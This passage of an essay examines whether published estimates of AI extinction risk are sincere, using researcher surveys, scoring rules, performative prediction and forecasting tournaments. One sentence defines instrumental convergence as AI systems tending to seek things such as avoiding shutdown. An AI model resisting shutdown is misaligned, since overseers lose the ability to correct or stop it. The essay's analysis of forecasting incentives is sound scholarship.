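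The same clustering makes the 5% median more sensitive to understatement than to exaggeration. AI Impacts reports that the 45th percentile of the combined answers to the three extinction questions is also 5%. So even if one respondent in twenty believed less than 5% and wrote a higher number, correcting their answers would leave the median at 5%. But if about 3% of those who answered the general question believed 10% or more and wrote 5% to seem reasonable, correcting their answers would raise the median to 10%.

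The low mean on the overall-impact question, 9% against 14–19% for the other questions, is harder to explain. The same people answered all of them, so a change in honesty does not account for the gap. The overall-impact question also told them to assume that very powerful machines will exist, which should have raised their estimates if it had any effect. The mean may have been lower because people had to divide 100% among five outcomes. Wording alone seems to have moved the mean by 5 to 10 points, more than the hundred exaggerators did in the example.

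Wording had a far larger effect in other research. Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) asked college graduates for the probability that AI will cause extinction. Those who first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X" gave estimates that were lower by a factor of nearly a million. A drop of that size would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million. People may therefore write "5%" just to mean "very small" when a survey asks for a percentage.

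Grace doubts that this explains her results. In the AI Impacts *FAQ* she published in October 2025, she argues that someone who believes one in a million and feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which can hardly be clumsy attempts at a tiny number. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject have had more time to come across other small probabilities, yet they give slightly higher figures than the rest. These are good arguments about the median. The lightning example may also have misled the college graduates by making them think a sensible answer would be tiny.

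Many people may have no settled credence on the question. The 2023 survey has other signs of this. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better than people by 2047, but gave the same chance for every job only by 2116, even though a job is more or less a collection of tasks. If a respondent makes up a number on the spot, it makes little sense to ask whether it matches what they believe.

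The trend is mild evidence that researchers were not using the surveys to raise alarm. The median probability given for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of people giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. During that year ChatGPT became famous and well-known researchers signed public warnings about extinction, so anyone who wanted to add to the alarm had an unusually good opportunity. If researchers had been using the survey to do so, their answers would probably have gone up.

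### Who answers

Even if every answer is honest, a survey can mislead when the people who respond differ from those who don't, a problem called non-response bias. The 2023 survey went to 18,459 working email addresses, and 15% of the people contacted took part. Of those who answered the general extinction question, 47% put the probability at 10% or more. Among everyone contacted, the share who hold that view could be anywhere from 7%, if no non-respondents share it, to 92%, if all of them do. Showing that the results are representative therefore requires evidence about the people who did not respond.

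Critics suspect that the researchers who did not respond are the unworried ones. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024) reports criticism that the survey's framing was alarmist. One critic, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, was invited to take part but declined after seeing the questions. If many researchers who share his views also declined, the survey would overstate how worried the field is, even if every respondent answered honestly.

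Grace replies partly by describing how she recruited people. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents received $50. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything. Many of them probably left before the third page, where extinction first came up. Among those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. In 2022 Grace also tried invitations with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for its warnings about AI, and the response rates were about the same.

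Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the researchers. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also responded less often, and those who responded gave higher median risk estimates, so their lower response rate makes the survey results slightly too optimistic.

Her best evidence comes from a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", meaning at most that it had come up in conversation a few times, the median risk of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Only about 10% of respondents called the subject a particular interest. So worried activists can't have produced the 5% median by flooding the survey.

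This doesn't fully answer the point about Dietterich. People who have thought about extinction from AI and find the question silly may be missing from the surveys, and respondents who have hardly considered it are not a good substitute for them.

The 2024 round included a link through which people could explain why they were declining. Tens of thousands of invitations went out, and 12 people used the link. Two of them said they declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research: campaigns to slow AI down, and attention going to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Like people who state an estimate to motivate others, these two were trying to influence what the public hears. Twelve volunteered explanations can't show how common this is, but they do show that some researchers consider a survey's effects when deciding whether to take part.

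Grace says opinions like these could account for about 10% of refusals, though she thinks that unlikely, and that the effect would be small even then. The 2023 numbers are consistent with this. Ten percent of nonrespondents is about 1,570 researchers, or 8.5% of everyone contacted. Suppose all of them would have given less than 5%, and the other nonrespondents resembled the people who answered. The true median would then be at about the 45th percentile of the answers Grace received, which is still 5%, so many more researchers would have to have refused for this reason to lower the median.

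Even a survey answered by every AI researcher could collect figures that people had chosen for effect. Respondents who had barely thought about the subject provide some indirect evidence of sincerity, since they have little reason to push a cause. The overall median is not clearly higher than the median among these respondents, as it should be if exaggeration by committed people were driving it. The mean is more vulnerable to exaggeration, because a few people can raise it considerably.

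### Why safety specialists give higher figures

In February 2026 a survey of 59 leaders in AI safety found a mean risk of 34% and a median of 25%, which is five times the median from the 2023 survey. Selection is a simpler explanation for the difference than exaggeration by people whose work depends on the danger, since people who think AI is very dangerous are more likely to work on making it safe.

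Selection alone could produce the whole gap. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 young researchers believe the risk is 5% and the other 100 believe it is 25%. If 2% of the less worried researchers and 40% of the more worried ones go into safety, the field gains 18 people with the lower estimate and 40 with the higher one. Their median estimate is 25%, although nobody has exaggerated or changed their mind.

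Selection doesn't mean the specialists are wrong, and they may have entered the field because they understood the problem early. Selection also affects the AI researchers whose median is 5%, because someone who expects AI to kill everyone has a good reason not to spend a career improving it, so neither group is a neutral sample of informed people. The two surveys were also more than two years apart, and part of the gap may reflect new AI capabilities that appeared between them.

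The specialists also know more about the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those least concerned about catastrophic risk were also the least familiar with basic AI safety ideas. Only 21% of respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as avoiding shutdown. Still, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

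Field's result suggests that learning the arguments makes people more worried, but worried people may also be more likely to seek out the arguments. A third possibility is motivated reasoning of the kind Kunda described, which could leave a specialist both well informed and biased. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations. It would help to ask students for their estimates before they choose a specialty and again some years later. If selection explains the gap, future safety researchers should already give higher estimates at the start. If the gap opens only after they enter the field, they must have learned something, begun to reason in a motivated way, or begun to exaggerate.

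Comparing people's public estimates with their anonymous ones could reveal exaggeration. Some informal evidence suggests that the public estimates are instead too low. *Existential risk from AI survey results* describes a survey that Rob Bensinger of MIRI ran in 2021 among people working on long-term risks from AI. One commenter wondered why the anonymous answers were higher than estimates that people had published under their own names. The commenter considered several explanations, including chance, respondents being influenced by knowing who was asking, and "publicity/attribution selecting for lower estimates". The last of these fits Coxon's claim about people trying to sound sensible. But this is weak evidence, because different people gave the anonymous and public estimates and the questions weren't identical.

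Asking a different question can also give a very different picture of researchers' worries. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers, "Our survey suggests not". The team objects that most earlier surveys asked researchers for predictions, and that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate and push it toward extreme promises and threats.

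The two surveys conflict less than this suggests. A person can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about something that is nearly certain to happen, such as a flood of fake videos. The 2023 survey found this too. When respondents rated how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, the spread of false information came first, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern. Yet 58% of respondents to the overall-impact question put at least a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome. The London survey shows that extinction is not most researchers' main worry, but it doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is.

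Grace also criticizes how the London team ran its survey. AI Impacts points out that only 4% of invitees responded, that the team doesn't appear to report any attempt to measure non-response bias, and that it seems to have excluded about a fifth of the completed questionnaires. Grace runs the rival survey, so she may be inclined to find fault, but that survey had a 15% response rate, and the difference is a fair point. We can't tell from it whether the London results overstate or understate researchers' worry.

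People also easily confuse support for a policy with a risk estimate. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. When Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers in 2023, only 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about the future, while 39% said faster progress would. Opinion may well have shifted, given how much AI has advanced, but the questions differ, and the kinds of researchers who answered might too. Even a real shift wouldn't reveal anyone's p(doom), since a researcher at 2% could want a halt and one at 20% could think a halt would only help less careful developers.

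### Answers that signal a stance

Political scientists have studied insincere survey answers for longer than anyone has surveyed AI researchers. They call it expressive responding when people answer to signal a stance instead of reporting a belief. Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks tested for it just after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, when his administration was disputing reports that the crowd had been smaller than Barack Obama's in 2009. They showed people unlabeled photographs of the two crowds and asked which contained more people. The answer was obvious, but 15% of Trump voters chose the half-empty picture, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters. Most of that 15% could presumably see the difference, but recognized the pictures and wanted to support their side.

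If people give such answers to make a point, fewer should do so when they are paid to be accurate. John Bullock and colleagues (2015) asked Americans factual questions on which Democrats and Republicans tend to disagree, such as how unemployment had changed under a particular president. Small payments for correct answers shrank the gap between the parties by more than half. Paying people a smaller amount for admitting they didn't know shrank it by about 80%. Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna (2015) also found that payments greatly reduced partisan differences in answers about the economy.

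One interpretation is that partisans agree about the facts much more than surveys suggest, and that many of them say what favors their party, rather than what they believe, when nothing is at stake. But the payments could work in other ways. People who stand to earn money may simply think harder, which would mean the unpaid answers were careless rather than insincere. Or they may guess which answer the researchers will count as correct and give that one, whatever they believe. Adam Berinsky (2018) used other methods to study political rumors, such as the claim that Obama was a Muslim, and found little sign that people endorsed them just to make a point. Expressive responding seems to be more common on some subjects than others, so a result about crowd sizes or unemployment figures may not apply to a probability of extinction.

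The AI debate does have some of the conditions for expressive responding. Field observes that the online debate has begun to turn tribal, with each side calling the other names such as "doomer" and "accelerationist". A researcher who identifies with one of these camps might write 60% or 0% to show which side they are on. Unlike a strategic exaggerator, they don't need to believe that their answer will change the result, so expressive responding is a more plausible threat to a large anonymous survey than deliberate manipulation. It could also push estimates in both directions, like the cancelling errors in the example. However, most of the people the 2023 survey reached had no particular interest in the subject, and people who haven't taken a side have no reason to answer this way.

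Bullock and colleagues reduced partisan differences further by also paying for "don't know" answers, and this may be the most relevant part of the research. It suggests that some partisans had no real belief about the facts and gave whatever answer suited their party. Many AI researchers may likewise have no real belief about the risk of extinction, and a survey that asks everyone for a percentage gives them no easy way to say so.

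Researchers can't simply repeat these experiments with p(doom), because they have no correct answer to pay respondents for. But a survey could vary the audience by telling a random half of its respondents that their answers will go to journalists and legislators, and truthfully telling the other half that theirs will appear only in a technical paper on survey methods. If the people with the public audience gave higher figures, some of them would be overstating the risk to raise alarm, and if they gave lower ones, some would be playing it down. The survey could also randomly ask some people to sign their answers, which would test whether researchers lower their figures to sound sensible. Neither design would detect people who give the same false figure to everyone, or who sincerely believe a figure distorted by their motives.

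No one appears to have published a test like this for AI risk. It is therefore unknown how much answers meant to motivate distort the survey estimates, or whether they make them too high or too low.

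## How incentives distort forecasts, and attempts to correct them

No one can check a p(doom) estimate against a record of similar catastrophes. Weather forecasters are easier to check because they give a chance of rain every day. If it rains on about 20% of the days for which they said 20%, their forecasts are well calibrated. If it rains on far fewer, they are overstating the chance, and the record shows by how much.

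In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) checked about 169,000 forecasts for 42 places in the United States over 14 months. The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day 4,930 times, but it rained on only 5.5% of those occasions. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were accurate enough to take at face value.

Bickel and Kim, who worked with one of the channel's meteorologists to learn how it made its forecasts, suspect that software caused it to overstate small chances of rain. Forecasters changed a description, such as "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than typing in a probability, and a program then made the smallest adjustment to the underlying numbers that would fit the new words. The program's cutoff for a dry forecast was 29%, so it seems to have handled a 5% chance and a 25% chance in much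 the same way. Bickel and Kim don't infer the motive given in a popular explanation, which is that the channel overstates small chances to protect itself, because people blame a forecaster for unexpected rain but hardly mind carrying an umbrella for nothing.

In forecasts for eight days ahead, the channel gave a 50% chance only 95 times and a 60% chance 4,082 times. This pattern almost certainly came from the computer models rather than from people avoiding 50% so as not to seem indecisive, because the channel's staff rarely changed forecasts that far ahead.

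It is hard to tell whether motive or software caused the overstatement in the same-day forecasts, which averaged about 9 percentage points in the warm half of the year and 3 in the cool half. Fear of complaints about ruined picnics could explain the difference, but so could forecasters typing "isolated thunder" more often in summer. Bickel, Floehr and Kim's later paper, *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, attributes the original results to the channel's "forecasting policies and tools", but a policy can have a motive behind it. Whatever the cause, anyone who knows the channel's record can read its "20%" as roughly 5%, whereas listeners have no such correction for a p(doom).

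### Economists who gain from standing out

The evidence of motive is better for economists. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999), Laster, Bennett and Geoum asked whether professional forecasters report their true estimates or behave strategically. In their model, an employer pays its forecaster partly for accuracy and partly for the publicity from being the one who got it right.

Suppose 40 forecasters all believe that the economy has a 50% chance of growing by 2% next year, a 25% chance of growing by 1% and a 25% chance of growing by 3%. Those who are right split a prize equally. If all 40 predict 2%, each can expect to win an eightieth of the prize on average. A forecaster who switches to 3% can expect a quarter of it, so others switch too. The switching stops when 20 people predict 2% and ten predict each of the other figures, because everyone can then expect a fortieth.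 The forecasters seem to disagree, although they all believe the same thing.

Laster and colleagues tested the model on 1,197 forecasts of US economic growth that 129 firms and other organizations gave to the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* over twenty years. They reasoned that independent consultants would gain most from publicity, while industrial corporations would want accurate figures for their own planning. The consultants' forecasts did stray further from the average forecast, by 0.82 percentage points compared with 0.37 for the corporations. Banks and securities firms fell in between, as predicted. Straying reduced accuracy, since the average forecast was more accurate over the whole period than the forecasts of all but one of the 38 firms with long enough records.

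Laster and colleagues call this evidence "necessarily indirect" because they never saw what the forecasters privately believed. Consultants may be more overconfident than other economists, people with unusual views may be more likely to start their own firms, or small firms may have less information. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* examines a related error, in which individual forecasters revise their predictions too much, and also finds it among people who do not call themselves professional forecasters. These people presumably have less publicity to gain, so strategy may not be the main cause.

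In this model, the distortion largely disappears from the average, because once many forecasters have gone high, others gain more by going low. The average of the 40 forecasts above is still 2%. A shared wish to alarm or reassure the public would push everyone's figures the same way, and averaging would not remove that bias. Laster and colleagues cite a possible example from 1990, when the economist Takatoshi Ito found that exchange-rate forecasts leaned toward whatever would benefit the forecaster's employer. Ito did not settle whether the forecasters were shading their figures deliberately or had come to believe what suited them. Laster and colleagues looked for a similar lean in the growth forecasts and found little sign of one, though few of the industries they studied had such a clear stake in the outcome.

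### Paying for honesty

A proper scoring rule grades forecasts so that people get the best expected score by stating what they believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the penalty is the square of the difference between that number and the stated probability.

Take a forecaster who believes that a disaster has a 10% chance. If she says 10%, her penalty will be 0.9² = 0.81 if the disaster happens and 0.1² = 0.01 if it doesn't. Her expected penalty is:

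0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09

If she says 30%, it is:

0.1 × 0.49 + 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.13

Exaggerating raises her expected penalty by 0.04, so she will say 30% only if doing so brings her an outside benefit worth more than that. More generally, for a credence p and a stated estimate s, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (s − p)². The first term depends only on how uncertain the event is, and the second is the added penalty for misstating the credence, which is zero when s = p.

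Because the penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, small exaggerations are barely penalized. Adding one percentage point incurs a penalty of only 0.0001. If each extra point is worth 0.002 to the forecaster in publicity or public effort, she does best by adding ten points, which gains her 0.02 and incurs a penalty of 0.01. Making the penalties ten times larger would cut her best exaggeration to one point but would not eliminate it. Someone who thinks an alarming figure could save millions of lives in expectation is also unlikely to care about any prize a tournament can offer.

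### When nobody is left to pay

Scoring rules fail to reward honest forecasts of human extinction because a forecaster can only be scored if humanity survives. In that case, under the Brier score, a forecast of 10% earns a penalty of 0.01 and a forecast of 0% earns none. The forecaster therefore gets the best score by saying 0%, even if she believes the risk is 90%, and raising the stakes doesn't change this.

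Someone who bets on human extinction can't collect after winning, but paying her in advance partly solves this problem. A skeptic could give a worried person $100 today and get $200 back in ten years if humanity is still alive. Without interest, the worried person would expect to gain only if she put the risk above 50%. But $100 invested at 7% a year grows to about $197 in ten years, so someone who saw no danger at all might accept the bet as an ordinary loan. If she put the risk at around 10%, interest would affect the bet's value to her more than the danger would.

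### When the forecast changes the outcome

Proper scoring rules also assume that forecasts don't affect what happens. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines forecasts that do. It counts a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes once the forecast has been published. The paper proves that, under every strictly proper scoring rule, a dishonest forecast scores better than an honest one in some situations. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it is an extreme such as 0% or 100%.

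The earlier example in which alarm spurs effort shows why. The risk there was 0.40 − 0.6P, where P is the published figure, and the self-consistent estimate was 25%. A forecaster who publishes 25% has an expected Brier penalty of 0.1875. If she publishes 32%, people work harder, the risk drops to about 21%, and her expected penalty falls to about 0.177. Her forecast is about 11 points too high, but a less likely disaster is easier to predict, which lowers her penalty by more than the error raises it.

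When alarm leads people to despair, the same incentive encourages false reassurance. In the earlier example, the risk was 0.10 + 0.6P, and the honest figure was again 25%. The forecaster scores best by publishing 0%, which lowers the risk to 10% and her expected penalty to 0.10.

In both cases the dishonest forecast makes people safer only by luck. Suppose instead that the risk is 0.30 + 0.6P, so that the self-consistent estimate is 75%. Assuming someone survives to score the forecast, the forecaster now gets her best expected score by publishing 100%, which makes people despair and raises the risk to 90%. The Brier score rewards her for making the outcome more certain, even if nobody wants that outcome.

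In simulations, Oesterheld and colleagues found that errors of more than 5–10% were common. For yes-or-no questions, they showed how to design a scoring rule that keeps the forecast that scores best as close to honest as one likes. But the rule would need to put millions of dollars at stake when the probability is near two-thirds and only a few cents when it is near one-half. With three or more possible outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee near-honesty. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also found that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating events, and proposed a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model where the user can audit the expert.

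Relying on forecasters who have little influence may be a more practical solution. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a prediction market, where people trade on what will happen, settles close to an honest forecast if each trader is a small part of the market. By this reasoning, the problem is more serious for a famous company head than for one survey respondent.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

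In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the largest attempt so far to apply these ideas to human extinction. About half of the 169 participants were experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The other half were superforecasters, chosen for their unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions a year or two ahead. From June to October they answered questions alone and in teams, wrote out their reasoning and tried to change each other's minds. The institute offered prizes for persuasive arguments.

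The two groups gave very different figures for AI. Hadshar, in an account written with the institute, lists the median answers for AI causing human extinction, which the tournament defined as a world population below 5,000:

| Extinction from AI by | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Different expectations about how soon powerful AI will arrive explain only a little of the gap between superforecasters and experts. In a survey after the tournament, participants had to assume that AI able to replace human labor cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters then put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the experts at 6%.

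Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other in months of debate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, this was true even of the most active participants.

The gap between the two groups' estimates could be explained by who took part, though some experts may have overstated the danger to get people to act, or some superforecasters may have played it down to seem levelheaded. The experts had chosen careers studying such threats, and 42% of them had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated extinction as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who remained may have been unusually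 committed to the subject.

Honest people can also fail to persuade each other. To move from 0.38% to 3%, a superforecaster would need evidence about eight times as likely to appear if the danger is real as if it isn't. Repeating the main arguments for four months would not provide such evidence if both sides already knew them and gave them different weight. The format may also have made persuasion harder. One participant recalled that teammates were "mostly anonymous usernames", and others blamed slow written exchanges and team loyalties.

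Karger and colleagues favor the explanation that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when the risk of being proved wrong is remote. They report that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Someone exaggerating on purpose would do the same, since nobody can check a forecast for 2100. However, these participants also overestimated how worried other people would be. Anyone knowingly exaggerating should have expected others to give lower figures, and participants had a financial reason to predict those figures correctly. Their mistake suggests that most of them believed their own forecasts.

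The superforecasters do not seem to have given low figures to dismiss the problem, either. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent various catastrophes, both groups gave the largest share to AI.

### What the first results settled

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across this and three other AI milestones, the experts had given the outcomes that occurred an average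 probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but not on the other topics. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, for example, and the experts were further off. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in whatever they study, which would affect their estimates even if they had no wish to alarm people.

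Across the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual in either group did no better than a formula that extended existing trends. People who did well on these questions were no more or less worried about the long-term risks than people who did badly. The results therefore give little help in deciding between 0.38% and 3%, though they weaken one reason for trusting the lower figure, that superforecasters would be better at predicting AI.

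### Asking experts again as AI changes

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the survey of May and June 2026. It asked for the probability that AI will directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years, and it asked separately about a world where AI progresses slowly until 2030 and one where it progresses rapidly. The median expert's answers were:

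| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

An expert who gives these answers can honestly put the risk by 2100 anywhere from 2% to 10%, depending on how likely they think rapid progress is. Splitting the question this way shows whether two people disagree about how fast AI will advance or about how dangerous it will be once it does. It doesn't specify how forecasters should assume society will respond. Some gave lower figures because they expected early disasters to prompt protective laws, so they were estimating the overall risk in each scenario, including the effect of such laws.

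The superforecasters gave smaller disasters higher odds than the experts did. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 at 70%. The median expert put it at 62% and the median member of the public at 35%. The low extinction figures from 2022 therefore don't mean that superforecasters think AI is harmless.

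### A dispute over one question

LEAP's first report drew criticism in November 2025 for presenting predictions about the panel's later judgment as the probability of rapid AI progress. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, then predicted what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match for what had happened. The average prediction for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

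A post on an effective altruism forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that the share of a panel expected to vote for an outcome is not the probability of that outcome. If all the panelists are sure that progress will end up somewhere between moderate and rapid, and that 40% of the panel will call it rapid, they should all write 40%, though none of them is uncertain about how AI will develop. A panelist who thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will vote for "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will should write 23%, and in her case the expected share does equal a probability. A reader of the report could not tell which kind of belief lay behind the answers.

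A co-author of the report defended the method because forecasters can be graded against a vote in 2030, but agreed that the report should make clear that the question was about the best match. By December 2 the institute had rewritten the result as a prediction about what panelists will say.

Another complaint in the post was that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress and that panelists had no lower option, which might have raised their expectations. The report's author answered that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. AI's progress in 2026 has made that scenario look much less ambitious, but testing whether the choice of options affected the answers would still require an experiment with different sets of scenarios. Nobody in the dispute produced evidence that the institute wanted a particular result.

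### Grading people on what others will say

To reward good forecasts for 2050 and 2100 without waiting decades, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predict other participants' answers and score better the closer they come. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, proposes such measures as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores for questions that nobody can grade in time. The idea is that if skilled forecasters try to get close to the truth, anyone predicting their answers has to think about the truth too.

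People who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower risk estimates. Among the fifth of superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts gave 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts, though this top group had only five people. Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, with whom many had been discussing forecasts for years. They may have already known each other's opinions.

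Reciprocal scoring has a serious weakness as a defense against motivational estimates, because it rewards participants for predicting what experts will say but does nothing to make the experts say what they believe. If every expert privately believes 5% but says 20% to raise alarm, a participant who predicts 20% gets a perfect score. The method would work better if the people being predicted had no stake in the answer and did not know each other, but such people would be hard to find among experts on AI risk.

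### Anonymity and nearer deadlines

Anonymity removes the personal rewards for giving a striking or respectable figure. It should work well against the motive in the economists' model, since nobody can become famous for an anonymous forecast. It should also help people who privately believe 30%, but say 5% in public to sound sensible, report their real estimate. But it doesn't stop someone who wants to move the published average, and it removes the embarrassment that might have kept that person honest. Most of the tournament's participants used usernames, but no comparison group used real names, so the results can't show whether anonymity made anyone more candid.

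Questions that resolve soon let forecasters be graded against real events. For example, LEAP asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count because the models had already been released. Precise wording makes it harder for forecasters to argue later that they were right, but it can also exclude events most people would consider relevant.

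A forecaster who wants to influence the public could answer near-term questions honestly, build up a good record and use that credibility to exaggerate the risk for 2100. Grading short-term forecasts would catch this person only if they exaggerated those too. Such grading is more useful for correcting sincere mistakes. Someone whose extinction estimate rests on AI improving very quickly should expect certain milestones within a year or two, and should lower the estimate if they don't arrive.

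### Forecasts with and without a response

The most direct way to separate a warning from a prediction is to state what response the forecast assumes. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, did this in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. All its authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments respond to the forecast by substantially slowing development, and such AI doesn't arrive in 2027, the forecast will not have been wrong.

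A forecast that assumes no substantial slowdown doesn't state how likely a slowdown is, so readers who want the overall chance have to estimate that likelihood themselves. The forecaster also needs to define "substantial" in advance, or almost any delay could excuse a missed prediction.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) explains mathematically when conditional forecasts solve the problem of forecasts that change their own outcome. In one of its examples, officials order social distancing if a forecaster puts the chance of many COVID cases above 50%, and distancing is certain to prevent them. Any single figure will then be wrong. But the forecaster can say that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it, which is correct whatever officials decide. Climate scientists forecast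 this way when they give future temperatures for several levels of emissions.

Conditioning a forecast on a response works if the forecast affects the outcome only through that response, and if nothing else influences both. The second requirement is hard to meet for AI. Governments might sign a treaty only after a frightening accident, which would be a sign that AI was more dangerous than people had thought. The risk given a treaty could then be higher than the risk without one, even if the treaty helped. A useful pair of forecasts would compare the risk with and without the same treaty in the same circumstances.

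Ordinary scoring rules can reward exaggeration in a paired forecast. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 30% without a treaty and 6% with one, and a government will sign only if her two figures are at least 40 percentage points apart. If she answers honestly, the government does not sign, and her expected Brier penalty is 0.21. If she says 60% and 6%, the government signs. The 60% then cannot be tested because it applies only without a treaty, so she is graded on the 6% alone, for an expected penalty of about 0.056.

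Boeken and colleagues offer two solutions. One is to tie the forecaster's reward to how well things turn out for the decision-maker, which can reward honest forecasts if both want the same thing. The other is to estimate how far the forecast was from the true probability. This suits repeated events, because a single yes-or-no outcome is not enough to make the estimate. Oesterheld and colleagues mention an older proposal to occasionally choose the action at random, so that the forecaster's figure for either action might be tested. A regulator could do this when choosing which AI companies to inspect, but no government would decide at random whether to sign a treaty meant to prevent human extinction.
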